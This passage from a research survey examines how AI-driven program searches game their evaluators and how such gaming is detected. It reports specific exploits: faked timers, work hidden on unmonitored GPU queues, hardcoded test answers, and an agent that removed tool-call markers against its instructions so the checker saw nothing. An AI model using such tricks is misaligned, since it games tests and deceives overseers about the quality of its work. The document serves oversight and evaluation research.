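The score curve was less reliable. A probe's training starts from random numbers, so the same design gets a different score each time it is trained. Kramár and colleagues believe the large early improvement came from the search picking designs that had scored well by luck. On test data, the evolved programs improved on the original by less than they had on the curve.

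Even if all 2,500 designs were equally good and their scores varied at random with a standard deviation of σ, the best score would be about 3.5σ better than the average. Averaging m training runs per design would shrink this false gain to about 3.5σ/√m, so nine runs would cut it to a third. To reduce the noise, the researchers had the evaluator train each design several times. Reading the code can't reveal a lucky score, because there is nothing wrong with the code.

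Late in the run, the best programs contained strange comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues attribute these to one of their prompts, which asked for an idea that nobody else would think of and added "Make it crazy with a capital C". Comments have no effect on how a program runs, so the evaluator did not filter them out, and later programs could inherit them. Without seeing the prompt, a reader might have taken the comments as a sign that something had gone wrong with the proposing model.

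The search did not score probes on known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The standard probe missed 2.4% of these. The early evolved program missed 42% and the final one 11%, although both had a lower overall error than the standard probe. This did not involve a flaw in the evaluator's code, and reading the programs would not have revealed these percentages, because what a probe detects depends on its trained weights. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search isn't optimising, which can reveal problems like this.

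### Errors that raise the score

Every evaluator needs a rule for candidates that crash or return nothing. In Google Cloud's circle-packing exercise, an invalid arrangement scores minus infinity, so an error can never raise a candidate's score. In a separate AlphaEvolve project, Kramár and colleagues found that some candidates had raised their score by crashing the servers used for testing. The evaluator had counted a missing response as a success, and the researchers changed it to count one as a failure.

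*Kevin* (2025), another project that trained a model to write GPU kernels, reports that the model wrote a faulty kernel and added an instruction to use the standard library's version if the kernel failed. The evaluator received a correct answer and gave credit for it. Anyone reading the program would have noticed this immediately, because it printed a message that the custom kernel had failed and that it was using the default. The researchers responded by giving zero to any kernel containing the words "try" or "except", which Python uses for handling errors. This rule also excludes legitimate error handling, but a kernel seldom needs any.

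### When the candidate keeps the evaluator's records

A program that cannot change its evaluator may still be able to change the information the evaluator depends on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, a benchmark scores the new versions, and an archive keeps those that still work. In one experiment, the researchers wanted the agents to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model the agents ran on. When its prompt became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything.

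To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model had imitated a tool call. On each task, an agent earned up to one point for avoiding invented results. If it had none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call. Its final score was the average over three tasks.

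Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes. It had replaced the markers with a different record format, although its instructions prohibited changing them. The checker found no imitated markers because the new format didn't use them, but the model could still invent results as before. Choosing by score would have favored Agent 114 over the better Agent 96, which scored 1.67 and had made real progress, for example by deleting invented results when no tool had run.

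This change is harder to catch by reading than the missing slice. The new lines are tidy, and a comment explains that they use a structured format instead of text markers. Most reviewers would take that for routine cleanup. They would object only if they knew the checker searched for those markers, and that information was in another file. An overseer therefore has to read a candidate together with its evaluator.

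The agents in this experiment could not see the checking code. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when agents could see it, so hiding the code seems to help, but doing so did not protect the records. It would have been safer to have code outside the agent write the records.

Programs can also distort their measured running time when the timer runs alongside them. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for which coding agents write GPU kernels, some submissions replaced the function that returns the elapsed time with one that returned a smaller number. *CUDA-L1* describes kernels that moved their work to additional queues on the GPU, while the timer waited only for the main one. The developers changed the evaluator to wait for every queue before stopping the timer.

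### Language models as judges

Evidence of gaming is thinnest for evaluators that rely on a language model's opinion. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from cheap models, but they say much less about this than about numerical errors. The risk is still easy to understand, because nobody can list all the inputs on which a language model will give a wrong answer, and a search keeps producing new ones. By contrast, if an evaluator accepts a list of the wrong length, a programmer can find the fault and fix it permanently.

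AlphaEvolve users who have a model grade programs for simplicity also risk programs gaming that grade. They can limit this risk by using the grade only to choose between programs that have already passed exact tests. Reading the code can catch the crudest cases, such as text included only to raise the grade, but it helps less when the reader and the model make the same mistake.

### How often it happens, and what people miss

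Collected cases can't show how common gaming is, because nobody counts the runs in which it did not occur, and striking exploits are more likely to be published than dull ones. Bäuerle and colleagues call gaming a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, and Kramár and colleagues say surprising failures of this kind were common, but neither team gives a rate.

Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify the failures in 420 records of their searches. About a third were crashes and similar errors, and about half were searches that stopped making progress. The remaining sixth or so were programs that ran but were flawed, and gaming is only one of four problems in that group. Gaming therefore seems to be a small share of all failures, though the figure includes only the cases that the model identified.

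The clearest count comes from *SOL-ExecBench*, whose automatic checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| What the kernel did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers and converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced the timing function | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moved work to a queue that the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved the answers from the correctness check and returned them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
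| Other exploits | 29 | 0.7% |

These kernels came from coding agents, not necessarily from an evolutionary search, so the rate may not apply to programs found by such a search. The rate also depends on what counts as gaming. The most common exploit, lower precision, is a standard way to speed up a calculation and is gaming only if the task requires full precision. If lower precision were not counted, the rate would be about 8%.

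The missed cases probably had more plausible scores than the published ones. Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because their program matched the score for no compression. If it had kept 20% of the tokens instead of the permitted 12%, its score might have risen by only a few points, and it would have looked like a better program. Similarly, in the overlap problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried first, a score above 0.411 has to be wrong, but a 3% integration error would have turned 0.37 into 0.38, which looks like a new record.

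The people who build an evaluator can miss even large exploits. GitHub users, not the developers, discovered that some kernels in *CUDA-L1* never computed their answers.

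## Tests of ways to detect or prevent gaming

Finding an exploit after publication is too late to protect the search. One remedy is to have a second language model inspect each high-scoring program before the search can use it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested this in a program-search system called Vesper.

### A second agent that inspects the code

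In Vesper, a coding agent takes a stored program as a parent, edits it, runs it and fixes its own errors. The evaluator scores the result. A separate agent then reads the code and checks whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring. If it flags a possible exploit, the program can't become a parent. This agent always runs on a cheap model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, even when the stronger gpt-5.2-codex writes the candidates.

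The task, as in Google Cloud's exercise, was to maximise the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a unit square. Each condition had two runs and a budget of 40 million tokens. In some conditions the proposing agents could also query a database of past trials.

| Proposing model | Database | Second agent | Candidates | Flagged | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | yes | 338 | 26 (7.8%) | 2.63599 |
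| gpt-5.2-codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | yes | 568 | 92 (16.6%) | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | yes | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0 | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

The second agent never improved the final result. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the stronger model, but their table shows a tie in one comparison and a lower score in the other. Inspection uses tokens, which may explain why the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates with the second agent. With only two runs per condition, the lower scores could also be due to chance.

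The stronger model did game the task without the second agent, and its recorded best score exceeded ten billion. Such a score is easy to reject because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. After the unfiltered runs, the researchers discarded every score above 3. This one-line rule left results at least as good as those from the runs with a second agent.

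That rule would miss a program that reached 2.64 by cheating, and many problems have no known upper limit. An agent that reads code would be most useful in those cases. But the researchers don't report how many cheats the second agent missed or how many legitimate programs it blocked, so this experiment doesn't show how accurately it identifies cheating.

They also expected a cheat with an inflated score to take over the population and make the rest of the search useless, but their unfiltered runs still reached 2.63599. The cheats may have appeared late. They may also have appeared in only one of the two runs, since the table gives only the better run's score.

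The cheaper model had no flagged candidates, and its unfiltered runs never recorded an impossible score. The researchers conclude that more capable models game evaluators more, but two models on one task are weak evidence for such a general claim.

### Looking for loopholes before the run

Google DeepMind's interface for AlphaEvolve uses a language model earlier, when a user tests a new experiment. A critique agent scans the setup for known ways to game it and summarizes what it finds. Its prompt contains patterns that the AlphaEvolve team collected during development. This is an easier reading task than Vesper's because the agent examines one evaluator instead of hundreds of candidates. A flaw found at this stage also wastes no computing time.

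Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent was good at identifying common loopholes and helped users find flaws in their evaluators faster, but gaming remained common. Checking for familiar tricks gives little protection against a new one, such as a list type that redefines how its length is calculated. Users coped by launching a short exploratory run, looking at how the search exploited the evaluator, fixing the evaluator and starting again. One said that it takes "a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

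The researchers did not compare gaming rates with and without the critique agent, and they say more work is needed before its advice reliably leads to better experiments.

### How often models game a test

Rates of gaming in related settings vary widely, mostly because the opportunities for it vary. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents a folder with a programming problem, some of its test cases and the script that runs them. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by editing the test files. On 145 well-posed problems, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each cheated once, and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated three times.

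Nine other problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. Codex hardcoded answers on four of these problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Agents sometimes had no honest way to pass the tests. A program search can reach a similar point when no honest improvements are left but the language model is still prompted for a higher score.

Claude Code also wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions for a fifth of the well-posed problems, such as a program that handles small inputs properly and returns 0 for all large ones. The researchers did not count these as gaming. Counting them would have made Claude Code's gaming rate eleven times as high.

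*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts deliberately planted in them. The agents took illegitimate shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, with rates ranging from 21% for a Kimi model to 76% for a Claude Opus model. Adding a rule about validation to the prompt was a weak defence, reducing the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek's rose from 51% to 59%. These figures come from two language-model judges, so they include the judges' mistakes.

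Writing GPU kernels is closer to what AlphaEvolve is actually used for. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write kernels for 250 problems. One problem asked for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The standard test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so none are negative. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged whenever it had the shape used in the test. The kernel passed, with a measured speedup of 374 times.

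Hidden tests with different inputs changed the results on 14% of the problems. Some of the affected kernels had ordinary numerical faults, so the share that involved gaming is lower.

### What readers catch

*EvilGenie* also tested whether language models can recognise gaming by reading code, and its results are the most favourable for readable output. Each model saw the problem and the final program, but not the session in which the agent wrote it. The test covered 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, including 12 known cases of gaming. On the well-posed problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. GPT-5 made one, mistaking an honest program for a heuristic one because it contained an adjustable parameter.

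Reading the code worked better than held-out tests here. Three heuristic programs by Claude Code passed every test, including those the agent had never seen, and a few honest programs failed a test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. But there were only 12 cases, and people reviewed mainly the programs that some automatic method had flagged, so a cheat that every method missed probably went uncounted. Hardcoded answers are also the easiest kind of cheating to see, since a table of answers doesn't look like an algorithm.

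Models did far worse on a harder test. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested them on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 invented the sessions under instructions to make the gaming subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one session at a time.

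That score is a macro F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and averages the results for gamed and honest sessions. Flipping a coin would score about 50%. A judge that caught only one case in eight and raised no false alarms would score 45%. The models tended to miss gaming rather than raise false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations but missed most of the gaming.

The judges were better at detecting mechanical tricks, such as altered tests, than tricks that a reader can recognise only by knowing the task's purpose. They also excused gaming when the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it was doing. The tidy comment in Agent 114's code, which presented removing the markers as a format change, could have misled them in the same way.

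Deshpande and colleagues write that people did well on both kinds of trick. But the comparison favours people, because human judgements defined the right answers and the researchers removed sessions that the reviewers had rejected.

GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it could compare several sessions. Program search allows many such comparisons, because every candidate has a parent and usually siblings. A judge given both the candidate and its parent would more easily detect a deleted slice or a missing verifier agent. Vesper's experiment did not test whether comparisons help.

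Zhang and colleagues measured how much gaming could be caught by reading code that had already passed good automatic tests. After the hidden tests, 453 kernels still ran faster than the standard library. Two language models read all of them, and both flagged the same six. People then checked those six and found that four, just under 1% of the 453, were gaming and two were legitimate optimisations. The researchers removed the four exploits by regenerating the kernels from prompts that no longer described the test inputs.

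Source code can also contain parts that nobody can read. Some submissions described in *SOL-ExecBench* stored compiled machine code as a long string of characters and loaded it when the program ran. Readable code still helps somewhat in such cases, because a reviewer who can't understand the string can reject the program for containing it.

Developers now tend to combine reading with other checks. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an automatic test of whether the relevant code can run at all, then a GPT-5 judge with a list of known tricks and an extra label for unfamiliar ones. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a language model reads every submission before the code runs, and people review only those that might become the benchmark's new standard of comparison.

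### Checks that nobody has to understand

Some checks work equally well whether or not a program is readable. The simplest is exact arithmetic. Computers usually round numbers, so an evaluator for circle packing may let circles overlap or stick out of the square slightly. If it allowed 0.00001, a search could enlarge all 26 radii by half that amount and add 0.00013 to its score. That would matter, because Vesper's best score exceeded AlphaEvolve's 2.6358 by only about 0.0002.

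An evaluator can remove the doubt by treating every coordinate and radius as an exact fraction and testing, for each pair of circles, whether

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

The formula has no square roots, so whole-number arithmetic can check it exactly. If two circles fail the check, shrinking all the circles slightly gives a valid packing with a slightly lower score.

Known limits provide another cheap check. *SOL-ExecBench* calculates the shortest time in which the hardware could do each job:

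T = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

A kernel that beats this time has probably skipped some work. But it may have exploited a pattern in the data, which the formula doesn't account for, so the developers investigate the kernel rather than reject it automatically.

Held-out tests are useful when no exact check exists, but they need to vary both the values and the shapes of the inputs. In *KernelBench-Verified*, the hidden tests kept the shape of each input and multiplied the numbers by 3, by 0.01 or by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed most of the failures, including the false ReLU. Testing with new shapes, as *Kernel Contracts* recommends, would have missed the false ReLU, because that kernel contained correct code for every other shape.

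Hidden tests lose their value when information about them leaks. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden tests it failed could adjust its program to pass those tests without fixing the fault. In program search, a person could leak this information by looking at the hidden results, changing the prompt and starting another run.

The same benchmark had a larger error, unrelated to gaming. It had timed the standard library with a common hardware acceleration for matrix multiplication switched off. Correcting this and adding the hidden tests reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so its kernels were on average slower than the library. On the middle level of difficulty, the correction alone reduced the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. Nobody could have found this error by reading the kernels, because it was in how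 the benchmark timed the library.

Other benchmarks protect the measurement itself. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in the software that would use it and measures the speed and accuracy of the whole language model. A kernel gains little by falsifying its own timing if the model still runs slowly. *CANN Bench* (2026) requires the submitted kernel to do the work on the intended chip and produce outputs that pass a check in each case. It also requires the evaluator to keep control of the measurement. Its developers don't publish exactly what triggers a rejection.

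Sometimes a reliable check exists but is too slow to run on every candidate. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) faced this problem in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, where they used AlphaEvolve to search for structures that prove certain optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. Checking one structure could take exponential time, so they also had AlphaEvolve evolve a faster checker, in some cases 10,000 times faster. They then confirmed the final structures with the original slow method, so nobody had to trust or understand the evolved checker. The slow method would catch any structure that the faster checker wrongly accepted, and a wrong rejection would lose a result without making the theorem unsound.

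### Proof as the strictest evaluator

For some programs, not even a slow test is available. Ordinary computers can't simulate large quantum programs in general, and no existing quantum computer is big enough to run the most useful ones. Testing still wouldn't be easy on a bigger machine because, as *QEDIA* (2026) explains, measuring a quantum system generally changes its state, and an unknown state can't be copied to examine later.

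*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces testing with proof. Researchers first write a specification in Lean that defines the problem, what a correct program must do and how to calculate its cost. They leave gaps for the program, its claimed cost and the proofs that both are correct. Teams of agents running on Gemini 4 then fill the gaps.

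The correctness statements are Hoare triples, written {Θ} P {Ψ}. For an ordinary program, this means that if condition Θ holds at the start, program P will finish and condition Ψ will hold at the end. For example, if x is greater than 4 and the program adds 1 to it, x will be greater than 5. A quantum state can satisfy a condition to any degree from 0 to 1, so the triple becomes an inequality that must hold for every possible starting state Δ:

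E[Δ ⊨ Θ] ≤ E[P(Δ) ⊨ Ψ]

The left side is the degree to which the starting state satisfies Θ, and the right side is the degree to which the final state satisfies Ψ. To prove a triple, one starts from Ψ and works backwards through the program, calculating at each step the weakest condition that would guarantee Ψ at the end. In the ordinary example, working backwards from "x is greater than 5" through "add 1" gives "x is greater than 4".

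The agents can edit any file in their workspace, so they could make a proof easier by weakening the theorem or changing a definition. An external verifier prevents this by rerunning each submission in a clean environment and checking that the theorems, and every definition they depend on, match the original specification. It also checks that the proof has no gaps or extra axioms and that the proven cost equals the claimed one. Poudel and colleagues relied on OpenEvolve's markers, which were not enforced in this way at the time.

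For four of the five problems, the quantity to minimize is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which require a lot of resources on error-corrected quantum computers.

| Problem | Best earlier cost | Verified cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating arcsin | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290 times |
| Energy loss of a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
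| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

In the fifth problem, which was to search a list with several queries at once, the agents reduced the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57.

Some of these gains came from testing rather than proof. Arcsin is unusual because an ordinary computer can test circuits for it in seconds if they use only a restricted set of operations. With those tests alone, the agents reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times below the earlier figure. Proofs in Lean then allowed them to drop the restriction and reduce the cost by another 11%. No such test was available for the three scientific simulations.

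The researchers worked out why the best programs are more efficient. The fusion program, for example, moves the electrons onto a grid of positions. At most two electrons can occupy the same point, so the program doesn't use resources to handle cases with more. But the researchers needed this explanation only to learn from the program. The proof had already established that it was correct, and other teams of agents could build on it without anyone reviewing the code.

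### The specification becomes the thing to read

A proof covers only what the specification states. Suppose the specification for the packing exercise requires only a list of items that weighs at most 10 kilograms in total. A program that packs nothing meets it. Adding that no other permitted list may be worth more rules out the empty list, but if the specification doesn't prohibit repeats, a program can pack C once and D twice. That list weighs exactly 10 kilograms and is worth 70, while the best list without repeats is worth 67. Every step of the proof that the program meets the specification would still be valid.

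In the quantum project, some candidates exploited loopholes of this kind in how a specification counted Toffoli gates, which are common operations built from several simpler ones. This lowered the official resource count without improving the circuit. The researchers and agent teams closed such loopholes by revising the specification. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore say that people need to audit only the physical model and the rules for counting resources.

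Reading the specification is a much better task for people than inspecting the candidate programs. People write the specification, it stays fixed during a run, and one careful reading covers every program the search produces. The reading still demands expertise, because Lean can't check whether a formula describes the right molecule. If a physicist typed the wrong sign, the agents could deliver a verified program for a system that doesn't exist. And for a task like flagging dangerous messages, nobody knows how to write the specification.

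A specification can also be too strict. For the light-sensitive molecule, the researchers required a correct simulation from every starting state, including states that can't occur in nature, because the earlier work had used the same standard. For the fusion problem, they required it only for states that electrons can be in. The largest saving on the fusion problem came from the rule that no more than two electrons share a grid point. An agent working on the molecule could not have relied on that rule under the stricter requirement, even with a valid proof.

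## What selection does to rare, harmful and hidden behaviour

A flaw in an evaluator does no damage until the proposing model writes a program that exploits it. Even if the model seldom writes such programs, one can still become the final result, because the search generates thousands of programs and keeps those that score highest.

### The chance of at least one cheat

Suppose each proposal games the evaluator with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of N proposals does so is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one is

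1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 2,500, roughly the size of Google DeepMind's search for Gemini classifiers, the chance of at least one cheat is about 92%. Someone who tested the same model on 100 proposals beforehand would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same problem for chatbots, which developers test on thousands of queries and then deploy on billions. Because some queries are riskier than others, they give each its own probability and calculate

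1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of the risk of a rare behaviour often comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to produce it. Each prompt in a program search contains different past programs, so a few prompts may often lead to cheating even if the average rate is low.

The evaluator also has to accept the cheat. If the model attempts one in 1% of proposals and the evaluator accepts a tenth of those, p is 0.001. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether this product predicts which loophole a model will exploit. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model on maths problems, with other language models as judges. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket. For each of 14 such answers, the researchers multiplied how often the model gave it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main training runs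 that led to exploitation, the answer with the highest product took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first answer to take hold in six of those runs, and the model's own rate alone predicted it in two.

Very rare habits did not spread in these runs. The original model gave one of the 14 answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers had to add the habits by fine-tuning. Even then, training had to reward an answer hundreds of times before it spread. A program search probably needs far fewer rewards, because it can store a single successful cheat and show it to the model again.

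### Why proposals are not independent

Proposals from one model share its blind spots. Suppose a model never cheats on nine tasks out of ten, but cheats in 1% of its proposals on the tenth. Its average rate is still 0.001, so a search of 2,500 proposals contains 2.5 cheats on average. But the chance that a randomly chosen search contains any is 10%, compared with 92% if the model cheated at the same rate on every task. An affected search contains about 25. Testing a model on a few tasks can therefore make it look better or worse than it is.

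In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured how much models repeat themselves when editing programs. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite edit a small program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid edit regardless of quality. Across 50 wordings of the prompt, a typical chain of edits contained only about 10 different program structures, compared with about 143 for random edits from classical genetic programming. Results for other models ranged from a single structure in one Claude Sonnet 4 chain to 225 in one GPT-5 Mini chain with reasoning. The programs were written in a tiny language for moving around a grid, so the numbers may not apply to Python.

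Using several models makes the proposals more varied. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results from a mixture that included cheaper models than from expensive models alone, and they suggest that the cheaper models' different ideas helped. A mixture may also find more loopholes in the evaluator, since one model may readily produce a cheat that another never produces.

Reusing winners causes the larger departure from independence. Suppose a FunSearch island holds ten groups of programs. Nine have about the same score, and the tenth contains a cheat that scores 3T higher, where T is the temperature. FunSearch's selection rule picks the cheat's group with probability e³/(e³ + 9), or 69%, instead of the 10% it would have if all the scores were equal. Most of the model's prompts then include the cheat, and p rises.

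*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a rare exploit spread through a search. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions, and the evaluator accepted schedules that left most of them out. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three. In 3 of 120 runs, each with 200 proposals, the best program cheated in this way. If cheats had appeared independently and only in those runs, about one proposal in 8,000 would have been a cheat, and even two in one run would have been unusual. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got its score.

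### How the score treats a behaviour

A behaviour that raises a program's score spreads, because programs with it become examples more often. A behaviour that lowers the score tends to disappear, because programs with it seldom become examples. A behaviour that has no effect on the score can persist by chance or because it is in the same program as something useful.

This division is an inference from how selection works, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. To see roughly how much it matters, suppose again that a behaviour appears in one proposal in 1,000 and that the search makes 2,500 proposals. Suppose also that the winning program is six edits from the seed, the median for mathematical tasks in the runs Pelleriti and colleagues studied, and that a behaviour stays in a program once it enters.

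| Effect on the score | Chance that the winner has the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Raises it enough to win | 92% |
| None | 0.6% |
| Lowers it | less than 0.6% |

The transaction cheat fits the first row. It was probably very rare among fresh proposals, yet it took over a run once it appeared.

In the permutation search, the digit-reversing idea lowered the scores of early programs and selection passed over them, but the idea came back later in a program that scored well. Selection removes programs from the population but doesn't change the model that proposes them, so the model can propose the same idea again. Pelleriti and colleagues observed this with individual lines of code. When a search restored a line it had deleted, it typically did so within about five rounds, and restored lines made up a growing share of the added code in 118 of 121 runs. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a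 harmful behaviour's disappearance from the population that the model has stopped proposing it.

The same permutation program also contained a simulated annealing routine that almost never ran and didn't affect the score. It survived because the code around it was good. The experiment by Gurkan and colleagues suggests what happens to such code more generally. In their chains nothing affected selection, and the programs mostly settled into a few forms that the model tended to produce. An overseer should therefore expect the untested parts of an evolved program to reflect what the proposing model tends to write.

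"No effect on the score" covers everything the evaluator doesn't test, including what a program does with unusual inputs after deployment. A 0.6% chance is small for one program, but a company that deployed the winners of 1,000 searches would have about six programs with the behaviour. The calculation also assumes that the behaviour is unrelated to the quality of the edit. A model that deliberately hid a flaw could put it only in its strongest programs. The chance that the winner had the flaw would then depend on how often the model added it to strong programs, and the average rate over all proposals could still look negligible.

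### Goodhart's law and best-of-N selection

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Best-of-N selection is the simplest setting for studying this: a model produces N outputs for the same prompt, and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score.

Researchers measure how far this moves the outputs from the model's usual ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output that selection picks, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and then average. If no two outputs tie, the answer is

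log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation ranks every output by score, with rank u between 0 and 1. Ordinary outputs are spread evenly over the ranks, with density 1, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first is log N + (N − 1)·log u, and log u averages −1/N for the best of N.

The formula gives 3.6 for N = 100, 6.8 for N = 2,500 and 12.8 for N = 1,000,000, so the divergence grows slowly. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound when outputs can repeat. If a model has two equally likely answers, selection can at most make the better one certain, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice.

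Best-of-N is a reasonable first model of program search, because evolution often improves little on it. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that, on the same budget, at least one simple method matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system in every setting tested. Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling after allowing for the longer prompts that evolution needs. With GPT-5 mini, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by 23% to 28% in the other three. Its lead was larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

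The formula can still understate how far an evolutionary search moves, because each round's winner changes the prompt for the next round. Picking the best of 96 proposals gives a divergence of at most 3.6. Six rounds that each pick the best of 16 also use 96 proposals, but their divergence from six edits made without selection can reach 11.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what such selection does to true quality. They let a large reward model, a network that scores answers, stand in for human judgement. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and selected answers with those. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

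R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the smaller model. True quality rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the score used for selection keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted a later test up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed or reduced the damage.

Random error alone would not produce such a fall. If the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected share of a high score's advantage that is real is

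Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When true quality and scoring error have equal variance, half the apparent gain is real, and true quality still rises with the score. The lucky scores in the search for Gemini classifiers were this kind of problem. True quality falls at the highest scores when those scores come mostly from errors, as happens when a program that games the scoring outscores every legitimate one.

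Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold that depends on the evaluator's error and on how readily the model produces good answers. They also designed a more cautious selection rule that does not get worse as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the simpler remedy of choosing at random while favouring high scores. FunSearch already chooses its examples this way, but its users still take the highest-scoring program at the end, when the risk of picking an error is greatest.

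Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the evaluator. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2aM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of human comparisons used to train the evaluator and a the fraction of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted shape closely. When data is not the limit, going from 2,500 to a million proposals raises the ceiling from 3.7σ to 5.1σ, so 400 times the proposals allow only 37% more improvement. When data is the limit, further selection can't add any real quality. Most program-search evaluators are written by hand, and their nearest equivalent to M is probably the number and variety of test cases.

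*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more alarming result about objectives that score only outcomes, as evaluators usually do. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed, approximate objective does worse than one that acts without any knowledge. Avoiding this would take an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants, or a limit on the agent's capability. But the proof concerns an agent that knows its environment well and can bring about a vast range of outcomes, and a circle-packing program in a sandbox can't do that. The result is more relevant to the paper's own example, a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid.

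Program search also provides direct evidence of Goodhart's law. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored evolved contest programs on the private tests used for official judging. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same private tests, so overfitting on that problem was not inevitable.

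Program search can also raise a safety score without improving safety. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better code to run a language-model agent on security tasks. One variant scored a perfect 100 on the 30 tasks used in the search, compared with 46.7 for the original, but the perfect score was an artifact. Other searches in the project produced programs with the search tasks written into them. One program assumed that every bug was an out-of-bounds read in the code that decodes UTF-8 text. The researchers therefore judge security on tasks outside the search.

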